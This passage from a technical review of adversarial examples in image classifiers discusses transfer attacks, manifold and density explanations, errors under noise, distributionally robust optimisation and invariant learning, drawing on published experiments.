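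The class-mean account makes its most definite prediction when the source and victim models have different classes. If all class averages were equally far apart, the directions from "cat" to "dog" and from "cat" to "horse" would have a cosine of 0.5, so an attack on cats would keep part of its effect on a victim trained on horses instead of dogs. The directions from "cat" to "dog" and from "ship" to "truck" would have a cosine of 0. Real classes are not equally far apart, and attacks should transfer better between related classes than these values suggest. Results from proxy-class attacks partly support this. "Lizard" was a good stand-in for "snake", but "boat" was a very poor one for "large vehicle", even though victims often classified clean pictures of boats as large vehicles.

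The feature account can explain both patterns that Richards and colleagues found, since a missing class should matter less when a similar one remains. But because the explanation came after the results, they are only weak evidence for it. Superposition would explain why their results varied more when the models shared fewer classes, because each new set of unshared classes would rearrange the features. However, averaging over fewer test classes would also increase the variation, even without superposition.

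The training task may matter as much as the list of classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset containing only the fragile features of an ordinary classifier. They trained networks on it with labels and with three methods that use no labels, then compared each network with one trained the same way on normal images. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks trained on fragile features reached 31% of the normal accuracy, against 79% for robust features. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and report that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained in different ways.

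That conclusion is too broad. They extracted the fragile features with a classifier trained on labels, which favours networks trained the same way. In the CDTA experiments, attacks from a surrogate trained without labels often fooled ordinary classifiers, although success depended heavily on the label-free method used to train the surrogate.

A more direct test would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with surrogates trained on all, some or none of the victim's images and classes. If shared features explain transfer, then when a mismatch in images or classes weakens a surrogate's attacks on the victim, a model with the victim's architecture should also learn less from that surrogate's perturbations.

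## Are adversarial examples out-of-distribution inputs?

Distance from the training data can't explain adversarial examples by itself. On one view, attacks cause ordinary out-of-distribution errors by changing an image until it is unlike the training images, where training doesn't determine how the classifier should label it. This would also explain transfer, because models trained on similar data would lack training on the same kinds of images. Standard attacks do move images away from natural ones, but random noise does too and causes far fewer errors, and some attacks succeed with images that could have occurred naturally.

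### Low density and the image manifold

Some researchers who consider adversarial examples out-of-distribution say that these examples have low density, meaning that similar images are rare in the distribution the training data came from. Others say that the examples lie off the manifold, the surface formed by all the images that the distribution can produce.

If 28-by-28-pixel images of the letter A in one font differ only in the letter's position, slant, size and rotation, six numbers describe each image completely. The images therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. An A at a rarely used angle is on this surface but has low density. An A with one grey dot in the background is off the surface, so sampling from the distribution would never produce it.

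We know neither the density nor the manifold of real photographs. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, describes $-\log p(x)$ as a common score for how unusual an image $x$ is, where $p$ is an estimated density. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, mainly learn the gradient of the log density. Recovering the density from this gradient takes a lot of computation and is prone to error in high dimensions.

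Even an exact density can be a poor guide to whether an image is unusual. Suppose normal images are plain grey with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each of their 150,528 values. The plain grey image then has the highest density, but almost every normal image is at a distance of about 39 from it, so a plain grey image would be very unusual.

A density estimate that doesn't come from the attacked classifier would be good evidence for the density view, and the distance from an adversarial example to the nearest possible natural image would be good evidence for the manifold view. Both need to be compared with results for random noise of the same size, since adding noise also produces images that no camera would take.

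### Standard attacks leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They knew the manifold because they had made the dataset, by randomly moving, slanting, resizing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked classifiers with a version of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image they could produce by transforming the same letter in the same font.

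The closest image was almost always the original one. The distance to the manifold therefore nearly equalled the length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The researchers found the same with EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

However, a random perturbation would also leave the surface almost at a right angle. If six of 784 dimensions run along the surface, the component of a random perturbation along the surface has only about 9% of the perturbation's length ($\sqrt{6/784}$), and the perpendicular component has 99.6%. Yet in the MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, noise rarely caused errors, while adversarial perturbations of the same size often fooled even networks trained on other images. Harmful and harmless perturbations can therefore both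 leave the manifold.

The search also kept the letter and font fixed, so a perturbation that made an E look slightly more like an F would count as leaving the manifold. This may help reconcile the result with the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained on the perturbed images in that experiment learned to classify ordinary images, so at least part of a standard perturbation must change features that vary between real photographs.

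### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. Let $z$ be the numbers that describe an image and $\mathrm{dec}$ the function that turns them back into pixels. The attack changes the description instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

For the synthetic letters, the researchers knew $\mathrm{dec}$ exactly. For real datasets, they trained a separate generative network for each class to approximate it. They required the original class to remain the most probable under the true distribution, since otherwise the attack would have changed the correct answer.

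Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, although these were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones. For example, an attack might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

The researchers then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on ordinary test images. The evidence is strongest on the synthetic letters. The relation was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, and on photographs of faces the generative networks were so imprecise that most of the "on-manifold" examples did not look realistic.

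In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues distinguish off-manifold from on-manifold examples to explain why adversarial training makes vision models more robust but less accurate on new images. In their account, training with off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training with on-manifold examples improves generalisation.

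Newer attacks use diffusion models to stay close to natural images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge the results, describes one called ACA, which maps an image into a diffusion model's internal space and perturbs it along a low-dimensional manifold in that space. Such attacks don't always preserve the correct label. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compared several of them on twelve ImageNet-style pictures and found that ACA replaced large parts of the content, while DiffAttack and Latent-NES kept the content and layout. If an attack replaces the object in the picture, the victim model's new prediction may be correct, and counting it as a success would overstate how often on-manifold attacks cause errors.

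### Pushing images towards low density

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports that adding a little Gaussian noise to some images is enough to fool several models. Adversarial examples made from these images also transfer much better, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. To explain this, the paper hypothesizes that such images lie in low-density regions of the data distribution, where models have had little training.

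If this is right, an attacker should try to lower the image's density under the true distribution, instead of only pushing the image across the surrogate's decision boundary, because models trained on the same distribution all lack examples in the same places even though their boundaries differ. However, the attacker doesn't know the true density.

The paper's Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) modifies the surrogate so that its input gradient aligns more closely with the direction in which density falls. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes two changes. IAA replaces the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth Softplus function. It also reduces the weight of some residual modules, the blocks whose output a ResNet adds to their input.

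Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) independently tested IAA and 22 other attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. The table gives untargeted success rates for four of these attacks, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. All the models were trained on ImageNet.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ordinary surrogate | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
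| IAA | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.9% | 50.2% |
| LinBP, which makes the surrogate more linear | 98.1% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 40.0% |
| PGD, adversarially trained surrogate (the better of two) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, developed a more direct method. They fine-tuned the surrogate so that its gradient $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ matched the gradient of the true log density, $\nabla_x \log p_D(x\mid y)$, where $p_\theta$ is the surrogate's probability for the correct class and $p_D$ the density of real images in that class. They wanted to minimise the average squared difference between the two:

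$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_x \log p_D(x\mid y)\rVert^2.$$

Expanding the square gives a term that depends only on the surrogate, a term that depends only on the data and can be ignored, and a product of the two gradients. The product seems to require the unknown density, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, if $a(x)$ is the surrogate's gradient and the density vanishes far from the data, then

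$$\int p_D\,a\,(\log p_D)'\,dx=\int a\,p_D'\,dx=-\int a'\,p_D\,dx.$$

The last integral is just an average of $a'$ over real images. With many pixels, the same step gives the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big),$$

where the trace adds up the second derivatives for the individual pixel values. Zhu and colleagues added this to the usual classification loss, fine-tuned for 20 passes through ImageNet and then ran ordinary PGD. They call the result the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA).

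With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, DRA raised PGD's success rate from 53.0% to 98.3% on VGG-19, from 20.9% to 95.6% on Inception-v3 and from 3.8% to 58.5% on a vision transformer. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 18.8% on the transformer. Under the theory, a targeted attack should instead raise the image's density under the target class. In one of the paper's illustrations, at a budget of 32/255, this gives a tree frog visible features of corn.

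### Does density explain the improvement?

The two attacks clearly work, but there is much less evidence that they work by lowering density. The observation about noise has a simpler explanation. If a little noise makes an image fool several models, the image is probably close to all of their decision boundaries, so a small change is enough to attack any of them. Such an image need not be rare. For example, a photograph of a dog that looks midway between two common breeds could be quite typical and still be near the boundary.

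Both methods also change the surrogate in ways known to improve transfer even in methods that make no reference to density. IAA smooths it, and LinBP came close to IAA on most victims. One of the adversarially trained surrogates did better than IAA on Inception-v3 and the transformer. Zhao and colleagues attribute IAA's lead over similar methods mainly to tuning the surrogate's settings for transfer. These changes cut the surrogate's accuracy on the clean images from 100% to 34.9%. Such low accuracy is no reason to think that the surrogate's gradient points towards low density, though it still could.

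The first term of DRA's loss penalises large input gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that a penalty of this kind improved transfer considerably by itself. Fine-tuning one surrogate with only this term and another with the full loss would show how much the attempt to match the density adds.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another explanation. It proves that one-step attacks on a surrogate fine-tuned in this way produce perturbations with smaller interactions. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several pixel changes and the sum of their separate effects. For small changes, interactions between pixels come from the curvature of the loss, so this explanation is closely related to smoothness.

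Zhu and colleagues offer some direct evidence that DRA moves images out of the distribution. An out-of-distribution detector based on an energy score rated DRA's images as more unusual than PGD's. But the energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, is computed from a classifier's raw class scores $z_k$. An untargeted attack lowers the correct class's score, which is usually the largest, so it can lower the energy score regardless of how the image's density changes. A density estimate from a separately trained generative model would be better evidence, despite the problems with such estimates.

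*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses "density" in a different sense. It treats an attack as sampling from the product of two distributions, one favouring images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class and the other favouring images similar to the original. Transfer is poor when the samples have low density under a second classifier's own distribution, meaning that the second classifier doesn't detect the target class in them. In the theory behind DRA, by contrast, low density under the data distribution makes transfer succeed. The 2025 account comes close to restating the definition of targeted transfer, but it leads to one useful prediction, that allowing a wider range of images of the same object improves transfer. The paper's experiments support this, although transfer remained fairly low overall.

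An image with low density under the surrogate's training distribution could be common in the victim's. The density view therefore predicts that attacks that lower density should lose some of their advantage when the two distributions differ. This is its most distinctive prediction, and none of these experiments tested it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their surrogates on the same ImageNet images used to train their main victims, and Zhao and colleagues excluded transfer between datasets from their study.

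### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect adversarial examples to a simple distribution shift, added noise. They argue that if a classifier makes even a few mistakes on very noisy images, we should expect it to also misclassify some images very close to the clean one.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image $x_0$ is flat and lies at a distance $d$. Let $w$ be a vector of length 1 pointing straight at the boundary. An image $x_0+z$ is on the wrong side if $w\cdot z\ge d$. If $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, $w\cdot z$ is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore

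$$\mu=P(w\cdot z\ge d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is -2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise, about $\sigma\sqrt n$, does depend on the number of values $n$, and is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The nearest error is therefore more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy image. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step.

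Making the classifier more accurate on noisy images moves the boundary away surprisingly slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. A classifier that looks nearly perfect in random tests can therefore still have adversarial examples whose changes people would not notice.

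To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and some trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. Training on noise also moderately improved robustness to attacks, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images. Several failed defences, which only made gradients harder to use, did not improve robustness to noise.

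The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related guarantee for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the error rate in noise is $\mu$ (below 50%), at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, and the five networks tested were already close to it. But the inequality applies to attacks that start from noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image.

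Inferring ordinary adversarial examples from errors in noise depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat, which is an empirical finding about these networks. A classifier could instead be wrong only when the noise vector is longer than a certain limit, set so that 1% of noise vectors exceed it. For a 224 by 224 image with $\sigma=0.1$, a typical noisy image would then be only about 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the theorem, but the clean image would be about 39 from the nearest error.

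### Where the flat boundary fails

The flat-boundary formula is less accurate for some individual images than for the medians. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.04$ received the label "frog". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of about 0.11 (the paper gives 0.081), but PGD found one at 0.159. For a panda image, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.08$ received the label "miniature poodle". The predicted distance was 0.246, but a targeted attack found an error at 0.189.

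An untargeted attack on the same panda found a different error, "indri" (a lemur), at a distance of only 0.024. The prediction used only the poodle errors, so this doesn't directly contradict it. But if the boundary with "indri" were flat at that distance, about 38% of the noisy pictures would be labelled "indri". If far fewer were, the boundary must curve away from the clean image, and noise tests would miss an important weakness.

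Adversarial training can also break the relation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated furthest from the line, and its errors were further away than its performance in noise predicted. On MNIST, adversarial training made a network more robust to small perturbations but lowered its accuracy in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ from 96.9% to 78.2%.

Ford and colleagues explain the MNIST result by suggesting that the network learned to threshold its input. If a network treats every value above 0.5 as white and every other value as black, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 has no effect on purely black and white pixels. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ has no such limit and would flip about 5% of them, or an average of 37 of the 784 pixels in an image. The network has learned to resist one kind of perturbation without becoming robust in general.

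The relation also describes one model at a time, so it doesn't explain transfer. Two classifiers could have flat boundaries at the same distance and the same error rate in noise, but a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient must have length $d/S$ to reach the victim's boundary, where $S$ is their gradient similarity. With $d=0.23$ and $S=0.141$, the similarity measured for the ordinary CIFAR-10 pair, the required length is about 1.65. A budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so such an attack could narrowly succeed. Noise helps explain why the boundaries are close, but we still need shared features or something similar to explain why they lie in related directions.

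### Adversarial examples as one case of shift

In a published comment on the features paper by Ilyas and colleagues, Justin Gilmer (who also worked on the noise study) and Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that fragile features are a special case of a problem already familiar from research on distribution shift. In their account, models rely on superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. An attack is then a search for the worst shift, while shifts such as nightfall or fog occur naturally.

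As evidence, Gilmer and Hendrycks point to models trained and tested on images from which researchers had removed everything but the finest detail. These images look plain grey to people, but the models still classified 50% of ImageNet test images correctly. Natural images therefore contain useful patterns that people can't see, even without an attack. Gilmer and Hendrycks also warn that adversarial training may replace one set of superficial patterns with another, since it makes models more resistant to fine-grained changes but worse on some others, such as fog.

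Ilyas and colleagues mostly agreed in their reply. They accepted that models should be robust to much more than small perturbations, and that errors on noisy inputs can indicate fragile but useful features. They added that researchers had usually seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved, whereas the features account implies that a model can become fragile by learning its task well.

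This version of the out-of-distribution view doesn't require an adversarial example to be off the manifold or even rare. Each of the altered letters made by Stutz and colleagues could have occurred naturally, but a collection consisting only of letters that fool the classifier has a different distribution from the training data. In that sense, adversarial examples involve a shift almost by definition. The view also claims that they share a cause with other failures under shift, namely reliance on superficial patterns, and this could be wrong. One test would be to train a surrogate and a victim on equally natural photographs, with different superficial patterns predicting the same labels in each model's training set. If Gilmer and Hendrycks are right, attacks should transfer less well between these models than between two that learned the same patterns.

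## Is there one theory of adversarial examples and distribution shift?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) comes closest to a single theory. It trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training distribution, and ordinary adversarial training is an exact special case. But DRO, like most of the other theories, describes one model at a time. It can limit the damage a transferred attack does to the victim model, but it can't explain why an attack computed on one model works on another. The theories below that compare two models start from properties of the trained models, so they don't predict how attack success changes when the models share fewer training images or classes.

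### Adversarial training as a special case of DRO

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss over the training distribution $P$. DRO instead minimises the largest average loss over all distributions $Q$ that are close to $P$:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L(f(x),y)].$$

$W$ is often a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The version written $W_\infty$ counts only the longest move that the best plan requires. A distribution is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ if moving every image by at most $\varepsilon$ can produce it. If the moves leave the labels unchanged, then

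$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(f(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, which equals the left. The left cannot be larger, because every $Q$ in the ball comes from moving each image by at most $\varepsilon$, so no image's loss can rise above the maximum for that image. The right cannot be larger either, because moving each image to its worst point within $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution that is also in the ball.

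A classifier that is robust to attacks is therefore also robust to some natural shifts, but only very small ones. Darkening every pixel value by 10/255 hardly changes how a photograph looks, but it moves the photograph outside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255.

### Sharing the budget between images

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, present Wasserstein DRO as the more general method. A softer version of the distance limits the average squared length of the moves instead of the longest one, so the adversary can save on some images and spend more on others. Suppose a dataset has three equally common images at different distances from the nearest error:

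| Image | Distance to nearest error | Squared distance | Limit of 1 for each image | Average squared distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | Fooled | Fooled |
| B | 1.3 | 1.69 | Correct | Fooled |
| C | 3.0 | 9.00 | Correct | Fooled 12% of the time |

With a separate limit for each image, the adversary can fool the classifier only on A, for an error rate of 33%. With an average limit, the squared distances for the three images can total 3. Fooling the classifier on A and B takes 1.94, and the remaining 1.06 is enough to perturb C in about 12% of its appearances, which raises the error rate to 71%.

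An attack that moves every image by at most 1 also moves images by at most 1 on average. A guarantee against an adversary limited only on average therefore also covers ordinary attacks of the same radius.

### Certificates for a whole ball of distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the softer problem easier to solve by charging the adversary for distance instead of setting a limit. For each image $x$, the adversary looks for the point $x'$ that maximises the loss minus the charge:

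$$\varphi_\gamma(x)=\max_{x'}\big[L(f(x'),y)-\gamma\lVert x'-x\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the price of a unit of squared distance. The worst average loss in a ball of radius $\rho$ is then equal to

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\big(\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(x)]\big),$$

so a problem about all nearby distributions becomes a separate problem for each image.

The penalty on squared distance has to be large enough to keep the adversary's best move finite. Suppose moving an image by a distance $t$ raises the loss by $t+t^2$. With a penalty coefficient of 3, the adversary's net gain is $t-2t^2$, which is largest at $t=0.25$. With a coefficient of 1.5, it is largest at $t=1$. With a coefficient below 1, it grows without limit. In general, if the coefficient is more than half the largest curvature of the loss, each image's problem has a single peak, and gradient ascent will find it.

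Any $\gamma$ above zero certifies that, with high probability, the average loss under every distribution in the ball is at most the sum of $\gamma\rho$, the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ over the training images, and a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. This also limits the error rate, because a classifier that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, which makes the cross-entropy loss at least 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.1 therefore means that the classifier mislabels at most about 14% of images under the worst shift in the ball.

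Sinha and colleagues concede that the sampling error may make their bounds too large for security-critical uses. They leave that error out when they plot the certificate against measured losses, so the close match in their plots doesn't show that the full guarantee is tight. The method also needs a smooth loss, which rules out networks that use the common ReLU activation. On MNIST, their training matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks, but it did worse against large ones.

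A robustness certificate for the victim covers any attack that stays within the certified ball, including a transferred one. This is useful to a defender, but the certificate puts the same upper limit on the attack's success whether the surrogate shares all of the victim's images and classes or none of them. It also gives no lower limit, since a transferred attack could stay within the ball and have no effect.

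The ball leaves out some natural shifts. Sinha and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, which is sensible for attacks on images. But a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia is then infinitely far from one where 1% do, however similar the individual X-rays look.

### Stronger adversaries in Brenier Meets Adversarial Training

According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), the penalty on perturbations that makes it easy to find each image's worst perturbation is impractically high for ordinary neural networks. It keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that the training is almost the same as ordinary training. With a practical penalty, the objective for each image has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor one.

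They improve the search by using a link between the problems for different images. In one of their examples, gradient ascent moves a point at (-1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and a point at (1, -1) to (-3.96, -2.00). The squared distances add up to about 36.6. Swapping the destinations would produce the same two adversarial points with a total of only 28.0. With the best adversary, no such reassignment lowers the total, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

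They built two adversaries with this property. The first runs gradient ascent on a batch of images and lets each image switch to another image's end point. The second is a neural network that moves every image along the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasteful crossings. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against both adversaries. They then tested the classifiers on attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, on two newer test sets for the same classes (CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2), and on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

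| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Switching end points | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 83.2% |
| Convex function | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.8% |

Training against either new adversary produced better classifiers than ordinary adversarial training on every test. But training without an adversary did best on the two newer test sets, by several points. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe their results on these sets as genuine generalisation, which is fair only in comparison with other robust methods. Training for the worst distribution in a ball doesn't help much if the actual shift lies outside the ball or is far from the worst case.

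The researchers also measured transfer by training the convex-function adversary against one surrogate ResNet-18 and testing its perturbations on four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. The surrogate mislabelled 2,336 of 9,085 perturbed images. The other ResNets mislabelled 82% to 91% of those images, and the transformers 73% to 81%.

The four ResNets also made many errors on images that the surrogate had labelled correctly, so this result does not show nearly perfect transfer between ResNets. They mislabelled 35% to 46% of those images, and 48% to 58% of all the perturbed images. The models tend to fail on the same images, though some of this overlap probably comes from images that are hard for any classifier. The drop in accuracy, which is easier to interpret, was 39 to 56 percentage points for the ResNets and 25 to 40 for the transformers.

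The attack fooled the other ResNets about twice as often as it fooled its own surrogate, probably because the surrogate had trained against it. The theory doesn't predict any of these rates, since cyclical monotonicity describes the best attack on one model. The experiment also doesn't vary class overlap, because all nine models classify CIFAR-10.

### Perturbed images as a new domain

A different approach starts with two given distributions and asks how much worse a classifier can do on the second. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard answer for two-class problems. For any classifier $h$ in a chosen family of classifiers,

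$$e_{\text{new}}(h)\le e_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda,$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are its error rates on the two distributions. The term $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in how often two classifiers from the family disagree. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the two distributions together.

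We can apply this to a transfer attack by treating clean images as the old distribution and images perturbed on a surrogate as the new one. The bound then limits the victim's error rate under attack, but it can be very loose because $d$ depends on the whole family of classifiers and not on the victim.

Suppose the family contains a fragile classifier that mislabels 5% of clean images and 70% of perturbed ones, and a robust classifier that mislabels 13% and 14%, respectively. The two disagree on at most 18% of clean images, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagree on at least 56% of perturbed images, because the fragile one makes that many more errors. So $\tfrac12 d$ is at least the difference, 38 percentage points. The limit on the robust classifier's error on perturbed images is then at least 51%, even though its true error rate on them is 14%.

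The example also shows that a large distance between clean and perturbed images doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. The distance is the same for both classifiers, but the attack works on only one. The inequality gives a maximum error rate, so an attacker can't use it to calculate a minimum success rate.

One could also treat the surrogate's training distribution as the old distribution and the victim's as the new one. This looks closer to the problem of mismatched data, but the bound then limits how many of the victim's clean images the surrogate mislabels. A surrogate can be accurate on those images and still produce poor attacks, as the CIFAR-10 surrogates trained with CutMix did.

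Different label sets cause a more basic problem, because the error rates and $\lambda$ require a correct label that the classifier can output. We could apply the bound to the shared classes only, but then it would not depend on which other classes the two models had learned.

### From robustness to a guarantee under shift

In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that a model that resists small perturbations also does well on out-of-distribution data. They call a model input-robust if the worst perturbation of size $r$ changes its loss by at most a small amount $\eta$ on average. Their argument starts the same way as the one for DRO. If a shift moves every image by at most $r$, it can raise the average loss by at most $\eta$.

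The second part is harder, because developers can check robustness only on their $n$ training images. For models that resist perturbations of size $2r$, Yi and colleagues proved that the gap between the training loss and the loss under the worst shift of size $r$ is at most

$$\eta+M\sqrt{\frac{(2k)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ the number of values in an image, $D$ the largest L1 distance between two images, and $\theta$ the probability that the bound fails. Unlike many other bounds, this one doesn't grow with the size of the model.

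For real images, however, the square root is enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image runs from 0 to 1, $D$ can be as large as 3,072, and with $r=8/255$ the exponent is about 6.2 million. $n$ would need more than 20 million digits to make the term small. Even if $D$ were only 100, the exponent would be over 200,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect more robust models to perform better under small shifts, but it doesn't guarantee this for a training set of 50,000 images.

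Yi and colleagues also say that their bounds are uninformative for large shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons. Their experiments used artificial corruptions instead. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at the strongest level of corruption.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, L2 | Adversarial training, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
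| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| Low contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |

Average accuracy improved a lot, but accuracy in fog and at low contrast fell sharply. We can't use the theorem to predict which corruptions accuracy will improve on, because it applies equally to all shifts of a given size. Many of these corruptions probably change images by much more than the training perturbations did, so the theorem may not cover even the improvements.

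### Invariant learning

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to stop a classifier from relying on patterns that predict the label in only some places. The classifier is trained on several environments, such as photographs from different regions, to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. A watery background would fail this test if it predicted waterbirds in one region but not in another.

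*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares IRM with adversarial training by writing each as ordinary training plus a penalty. It also introduces domain-wise adversarial training, which applies the same perturbation to all the images from one environment. The formulas below leave out constant factors, and the IRM formula applies to the method's practical version with a linear classifier that has no constant term.

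| Method | Penalty in one environment |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert$ |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | $\lVert\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\rVert$ |
| IRM | $\big(\mathbb{E}[x\cdot\nabla_x L]\big)^2$ |

Adversarial training penalises the average length of the input gradients. The domain-wise version penalises the length of their average, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out, leaving the direction that many images share. Xin and colleagues expect this shared direction to come largely from a common background, such as grass. The IRM penalty also averages over the environment, but it first multiplies each gradient by its image.

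The domain-wise penalty and the IRM penalty are similar but not interchangeable. Suppose an environment has two one-pixel images, $x=1$ with the label +1 and $x=-1$ with the label -1, and a classifier's score is $0.5x$. The gradients of the logistic loss with respect to the pixel are -0.19 and 0.19. They cancel, so the domain-wise penalty is 0, but the IRM penalty is about 0.04. Training that removes one penalty can therefore leave the other in place.

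Xin and colleagues also proved that if each environment contains a single image, the penalties for IRM and a version of their method are the same apart from a constant factor and a bias term. But this holds for a perturbation that scales all the pixel values up or down slightly ($\pm\varepsilon x$), which is usually not the worst-case perturbation. And with one image per environment, the idea of a pattern that holds across environments loses most of its meaning.

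A controlled test used training pictures whose backgrounds matched the object's class and test pictures with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.6%, a small gain for a method meant to remove the influence of backgrounds.

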